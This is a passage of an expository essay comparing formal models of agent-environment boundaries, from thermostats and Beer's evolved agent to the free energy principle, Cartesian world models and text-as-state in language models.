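The second premise has two problems. Switching a heater on is a change, so it involves two successive states. The force between a hand and a cup depends on the positions of both, so it doesn't belong to the state of either one alone. We can fix both problems by using the joint state over time, which determines the change and the force. But the event is then a function of states and needn't be a component of any of them.

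With that repair, the conclusion describes what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called an absolute system. Agmon (2014), in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, explains that such a system includes every relevant variable, so the same starting state always leads to the same trajectory. If two runs from the same state diverge, the model is missing a relevant variable. An organism can form an absolute system only together with its environment. The combined system is closed and has a joint update map, and its variables needn't include an action.

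The argument doesn't show that there is no action. A complete description of a gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature isn't on the list, but we can calculate it from the list, which is a good reason not to call it a fiction. An action can likewise be a function of the joint state, and that function is a readout. The readout is then something the modeller chooses to calculate, rather than an ingredient of the model. Agmon also makes such a choice, calling the agent's influence on its environment "motor" and defining the agent's behaviour as its trajectory of motor outputs.

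The claim that embedded agents have no well-defined channels raises a separate problem. Suppose an overheated room can reset the counting thermostat's counter. The original model is then wrong, because it allows only temperature readings to change the counter. We can correct it by adding "overheated" to the set of observations, even though no sensor reports it. Any influence on the agent can become an observation in this way, but if we add enough observations, the interface no longer simplifies anything.

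### An agent that knows its own action

An agent that reasons about itself using a model with only states may be unable to evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any payoff given that it takes the $10 is undefined (0/0).

If there is some uncertainty about which action an agent will take, the probability conditional on an action is defined but not necessarily useful. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, worth 5, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits and sends it down the right path, worth 10. If the damage reduces the payoff by 100, the expected payoff given that the agent goes right is −90. The agent therefore keeps going left, although an undamaged agent would do better on the right.

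Agents that reason by proof can go wrong too. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P. A proof would then make P true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false first half is true in logic. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, we can prove P. So with enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

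These problems don't arise if the environment is a function of the action. If we set the input to "take the $10", the function returns $10, whatever the agent's readout is. But someone has to supply this function, and if the environment contains a copy of the agent, they have to decide whether the copy's choice changes with the input. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this.

### Motor functions and motor variables

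Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that together produce the agent's behaviour. We can write such a pair as

dx/dt = F(x, S(y)) and dy/dt = G(y, M(x)),

where x is the agent's state and y the environment's. The function S gives the sensory input and M the motor output, so M is a readout. There is no separate variable for the action, but the equations still show where it enters.

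Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, gives the equations for a simulated agent that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It has 14 neurons, two of which drive its motors. If their outputs are o₁ and o₂, each between 0 and 1, and h is the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, then

dh/dt = 5(o₁ − o₂).

The states of 14 neurons therefore affect the movement only through one number between −5 and 5. The agent stays still whether both outputs are 0.3 or both are 0.9. When a diamond starts exactly overhead, nothing breaks the symmetry between the two sides of the agent, so the outputs stay equal and the agent catches the diamond it should avoid. The coupled system's 16 variables are the 14 neuron states and the object's two coordinates relative to the agent, and they include neither the velocity nor a motor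 command.

Other models of the sensorimotor loop, the cycle from sensing to movement and back, give the motor command its own variable. *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes the environment, the sensors, the internal state x, the motor command m and the body's configuration. The internal state determines the command's rate of change, dm/dt = M(x).

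Because this equation is separate, a modeller can delete it and let m vary freely. This leaves the *sensorimotor environment*, the relation between every possible command and what the sensors would register. For example, the retinal image of a horizontal line curves if the eye looks above the line but stays straight if the eye moves along it. This holds whether or not anyone makes these movements, and it depends on the body and surroundings but not on the brain. Restoring the equation gives the trajectories that the agent actually produces. Buhrmann and colleagues regard the division between agent and environment as a convention that the modeller should apply consistently.

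Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, represent the world, the sensors, the agent and the actuators with four variables, each with its own rule for the probabilities of its next value. If the policy is random, the actuator variable holds the result of the draw, like the stored action of the robot that tosses a coin, so a function like Beer's M can't replace that variable.

Ay and Löhr use their model to define an agent's *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the parts of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. For a finite, deterministic world, one of their constructions amounts to partition refinement applied to the environment, with sensor values as outputs and actions as inputs. Suppose a closed box may contain a lamp. An agent that can open the box can tell whether the lamp is there, but the two possibilities are the same for an agent that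 can't open it and gets no other sign of the lamp. We couldn't express this difference between the agents without a set of actions.

### Actions with their own equation

According to the *free energy principle*, a theory from neuroscience, organisms act and perceive in ways that keep their sensory states unsurprising. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, divide the world into four sets of variables:

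- external states, such as forces and temperatures;
- sensory states, through which external states influence internal ones;
- internal states, such as the activity of neurons;
- action, through which internal states influence external ones (other work on the principle often uses the term "active states").

Sensory states and action together form a *Markov blanket*. This means that once we know their values, the internal states give no further information about the external states, and vice versa.

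Action isn't a readout here, because it has its own differential equation. Action and internal states both change so as to reduce a quantity F, the free energy, which depends on sensory and internal states. In a simplified version, let s be the sensed angle of an arm, μ the expected angle and F = (s − μ)²/2. If increasing the command a by one would raise the sensed angle by one, then

da/dt = μ − s.

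Suppose the arm is stuck at 20 degrees while the expected angle stays at 30. The command then rises by 10 units per second, so the same s and μ can occur with a command of 10, 20 or 30, depending on how long the arm has been stuck. The command therefore carries information from one moment to the next, and we have to store it in the agent's state to turn the agent into a Moore machine.

Friston and Ao then fold the action in another way. They replace it with the average action for each external state plus a fluctuation, so that the average motion depends only on the external state. They call this motion a policy, which is different from a rule for choosing actions. The replacement is exact as long as we keep the fluctuation, but to derive long-run probabilities they assume that the fluctuations are uncorrelated over time. (They soften this assumption by counting rates of change among the states.)

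The counting thermostat shows how treating part of an action as random can cause errors. At 19 degrees, the heater is off when the room is cooling and on when it is warming, so on average it is on half the time. If we treat the difference from this average as a coin toss, the room moves from 19 to 18 or 20 with equal probability. As in the real cycle, it spends half its time at 19 and a quarter each at 18 and 20. But half of its visits to 20 are now followed by 19 and then 20 again, which never happens in the real cycle. This error doesn't matter for questions about long-run probabilities, which Friston and Ao use to characterise an agent, but it does matter for predicting the next temperature.

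Critics of the partition object that a statement about influences doesn't imply one about statistical independence. Suppose an external bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. A sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time at each step, and the internal state stores the previous reading. The bit influences the internal state only through the sensor. If the present reading is 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. That probability rises to about 0.99 if the stored reading is also 1, and falls to 0.5 if the stored reading is 0. So the internal state gives information about the bit that the present sensory state doesn't. This happens whenever an agent remembers something about its surroundings that its present sensory state and action don't reveal. Conditioning on the whole history of readings would restore independence here, but that isn't the condition in the definition.

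Another criticism is that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model and needn't be the boundary of an agent. In a simple model of a metal bar in thermal equilibrium, where each segment interacts only with its neighbours, any two segments form a blanket around the stretch between them, but that stretch doesn't act in the ordinary sense. We therefore have to identify an agent by other means before we can use the partition to decide where its actions belong.

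### Goals about actions and goals about states

A *Cartesian world model*, a formalism from AI safety research, has sets of environment states, observations, internal states and actions, along with four maps:

- *decide* gives the action from the internal state;
- *execute* gives the next environment state from the present one and the action;
- *observe* gives the observation from the new environment state and the action;
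- *orient* gives the next internal state from the observation and the present internal state.

So *decide* is a readout and *orient* is an update function. Keeping *decide* separate from *execute* distinguishes the agent's choice from its result.

The agent's utility can depend on any combination of the four sets. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about environment states, while one that only wants to twitch cares about actions. An agent that would put wires in its own brain cares about internal states, and one that would happily live in a virtual reality cares about observations. The four sets have 15 non-empty combinations, but merging actions with internal states leaves only seven, because the 12 combinations that include actions, internal states or both reduce to four.

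If we store the action in the state and keep the readout that picks it out, we can still check whether a utility depends only on the action. Without the readout, we can't distinguish a machine whose utility favors twitching from one whose utility favors a particular internal state, because both utilities just rank some states above others.

Even without merging the sets, we can rewrite a utility over actions, U(a), as a utility over internal states, U(decide(i)). The reverse isn't always possible. A thermostat's preference for a count of 0 over a count of 1 can't be rewritten as a preference about the heater, which is off in both states. The two kinds of goal can also lead to different behavior if someone changes *decide*. Suppose the internal state that used to produce a twitch now produces stillness. An agent that values twitching then has a reason to leave that state, but one that values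 the state itself doesn't.

Merging actions with environment states has a similar effect. Suppose the environment is a single switch and an agent toggles it at every step. An agent that always preferred one position would leave the switch there, so this agent can't be maximising a fixed preference about the position unless it is indifferent between the two. But if the environment's state also records whether the agent has just toggled the switch, a utility function over environment states can reward toggling, and we can no longer rule out that the agent is maximising one.

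Some agents in this framework value the map *decide* itself. Such an agent might want to answer questions the way a certain person would, regardless of what the answers lead to. Without a readout, its utility has nothing to refer to. The framework treats the boundary between agent and environment as part of the model, not of the world. This raises the worry that an agent might come to see itself as the whole universe, which would turn a utility over decisions into one over environment states.

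### A moving arm

An arm can count as the agent's state, its action or its environment. Suppose an arm is at 20 degrees and the brain sends a command to raise it by 10. The muscle raises the arm to 30 degrees with probability 0.9, and otherwise the arm stays at 20.

Virgo and colleagues allow the environment to include the agent's position, so the arm's angle can be an environment state and the command can be the action. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a common robotics formulation in which the state is the configuration of the whole body in its environment and the motor command is a separate input. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) instead treats actions as body configurations, which depend on motor activity, the current action and the environment.

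| Treatment | Arm's angle | Action | Where the command fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer's simulated agent | Relative position of agent and object | Velocity | Nowhere, since the motor neurons set the velocity directly |
| Buhrmann and colleagues | Body configuration | Motor command | Between command and body |
| Friston and Ao | External state | Activity of motor neurons | In the external dynamics |
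| Cartesian world model | Environment state | Output of *decide* | In *execute* |
| Agmon | Agent state | Motor influence on the environment | Inside the agent |
| *Embodied observations* | Action | Body configuration | Between motor activity and action |

These treatments can all describe the same joint dynamics, but they describe the agent differently. Suppose raising the arm is the best thing to do. If the boundary is at the nerve, the agent always makes the best choice but has an unreliable arm, whereas if the boundary is at the skin, the agent does the wrong thing 10% of the time. A test that compares actions with an optimal policy could therefore pass a person under the first boundary and fail the same person under the second.

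The boundary also affects what the agent knows about its own actions. A person who can't see or feel the arm can still use the command to infer that the arm moved 30 degrees with probability 0.9 or 20 degrees with probability 0.1. If the action is the movement, the person doesn't know which action occurred, so they can't do the POMDP belief update, which takes the action as an input. The command is therefore the better choice of action for modelling what the agent knows, although the movement is better for predicting whether the arm will knock over a cup.

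If a wall blocks the arm, the arm's angle also depends on the wall, which is outside the agent. An action defined as a body configuration is then no longer a function of the agent's state alone, even if the muscle works perfectly. *Embodied observations* allows for this by making the action depend on the environment, so in its model the action is a state variable of the coupled system and not just the agent's output.

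*G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* points out a drawback of merging the body and its surroundings into one state. Describing a straight rod in a plane takes three numbers, two for its position and one for its angle. Adding a joint in the middle adds a fourth number, so the modeller needs a new state space and a new transition function. If the same body moves to another environment, nothing in the old model determines what its sensors will register there. The merged model keeps the command separate from the state, but it no longer separates the body from the environment, so the modeller can't change either one alone.

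### Outputs that serve as memory

Agents can also store information outside themselves. Suppose we remove the counting thermostat's memory and give it a slate that holds one digit. At each step it reads the temperature and the digit, writes down the new count and sets the heater by the same rule as before.

The thermostat now has only one internal state, and its action consists of a heater setting and a digit. If we record the digit and the temperature just after each time the thermostat writes, we get the same four-step cycle and the same joint update map as for the original thermostat. So we can't tell from the map alone whether the count is in the agent or on the slate.

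All the formalisms above would normally treat the digit as part of the environment: y in Beer's coupled equations, the world variable for Ay and Löhr, an external state for Friston and Ao, and an environment state in a Cartesian world model. Writing the digit is then an action, and reading it is an observation. The thermostat now has three effective actions instead of two, because writing 0 and writing 1 leave the slate in different states. If we draw the boundary around both the thermostat and the slate, the digit becomes internal and we recover the original three-state Moore machine.

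Philosophers debate a similar case. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) discusses the "extended mind" thesis of Clark and Chalmers, who imagine two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga. Critics reply that interacting closely with an object doesn't make it part of one's mind. The formal models don't settle this debate, but in them a wider boundary changes what counts as an input. If a stranger can write in the notebook, anyone who counts the notebook as part of Otto's state must also count the stranger's writing as an input to Otto, even before he reads it.

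Learning to use external memory can be hard. Suppose a robot sees a light on the left or right, walks down a corridor and must then turn toward the side where the light was. It has no internal memory but can write one bit on a slate and read it later. Let the bit match the light with probability (1 + w)/2, and let the robot's turn follow the bit with probability (1 + r)/2. If neither probability depends on the side, the robot succeeds with probability

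(1 + wr)/2.

A robot that starts out writing the bit at random (w = 0) and ignoring it (r = 0) succeeds half the time, and improving only its writing or only its reading doesn't help. With w = r = 0.2 it succeeds 52% of the time, and with w = r = 1 it always succeeds.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning methods treat such missing memory as noise, which obscures the value of actions like writing notes. They conclude that agents need a second principle besides maximising reward. They call it coherence, a drive toward a good coupling between agent and environment. The corridor example supports the claim that learning is difficult, but the policy with the highest reward still uses the slate perfectly. The example is therefore a reason to improve how the robot explores, but it doesn't by itself show that the robot needs a different goal.

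They also say that state and action become entangled when the agent lacks a state that summarises the past. In the corridor, writing a bit is an action at the start, and the bit is part of the state at the end. Both descriptions are correct because the action happens at one time step and its result persists to a later one.

### Text as state

Some language models have no memory between steps except the text so far. At each step, the model takes this text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The software around the model draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. (It may also save intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but the text determines these as well.)

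*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents built around a language model with the brain, where different systems keep their own internal states. In these agents, whatever the model carries from one step to the next has to pass through tokens. The surrounding software, or *runtime*, builds the model's input, stores its memory, runs its tools and determines when to stop. What counts as the agent's state therefore depends on whether we treat the runtime as part of the agent.

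| Boundary | State | Observation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around the model | A single state | The whole text so far | The next token |
| Around the model, its text and the runtime | The text and any settings the runtime keeps | Messages and tool results | Messages and tool calls |

With the narrow boundary, the model is a one-state Mealy machine with a random output. With the wide boundary, each token becomes part of the state, and most tokens needn't be actions. The stored tokens affect what follows, as a queue of pending actions does, so we can't drop them from the state.

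A guessing game shows how this state differs from a person's. Suppose a person secretly chooses a number from 1 to 100 and says "I've chosen". The person is then in one of 100 possible states, one for each number. If a language model produces the same words without writing a number anywhere, it has only one possible state, because the text is the same whichever number comes up later. When someone asks whether the number is above 50, the model can answer "yes" with probability ½, then give later answers that fit the earlier ones. If it uses the right probabilities throughout, it behaves identically to a person who chose at random. But if the model first writes "37" in a private scratchpad, the number is part of its state. The runtime handles "37" as an output, but the person asking the questions sees no action.

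Since the text is both the model's input and its memory, changing how the runtime records something can change what the model does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that even apparently superficial changes to prompts, formats and stored memory can do this. It also warns that a model's written reasoning needn't be a faithful account of how it reached its answer. Even unfaithful reasoning is part of the state if later outputs depend on it. If replacing one line of reasoning with another leaves the probabilities of all later outputs unchanged, the two texts are behaviourally equivalent, like two states of the thermostat that differ only in the idle bit.
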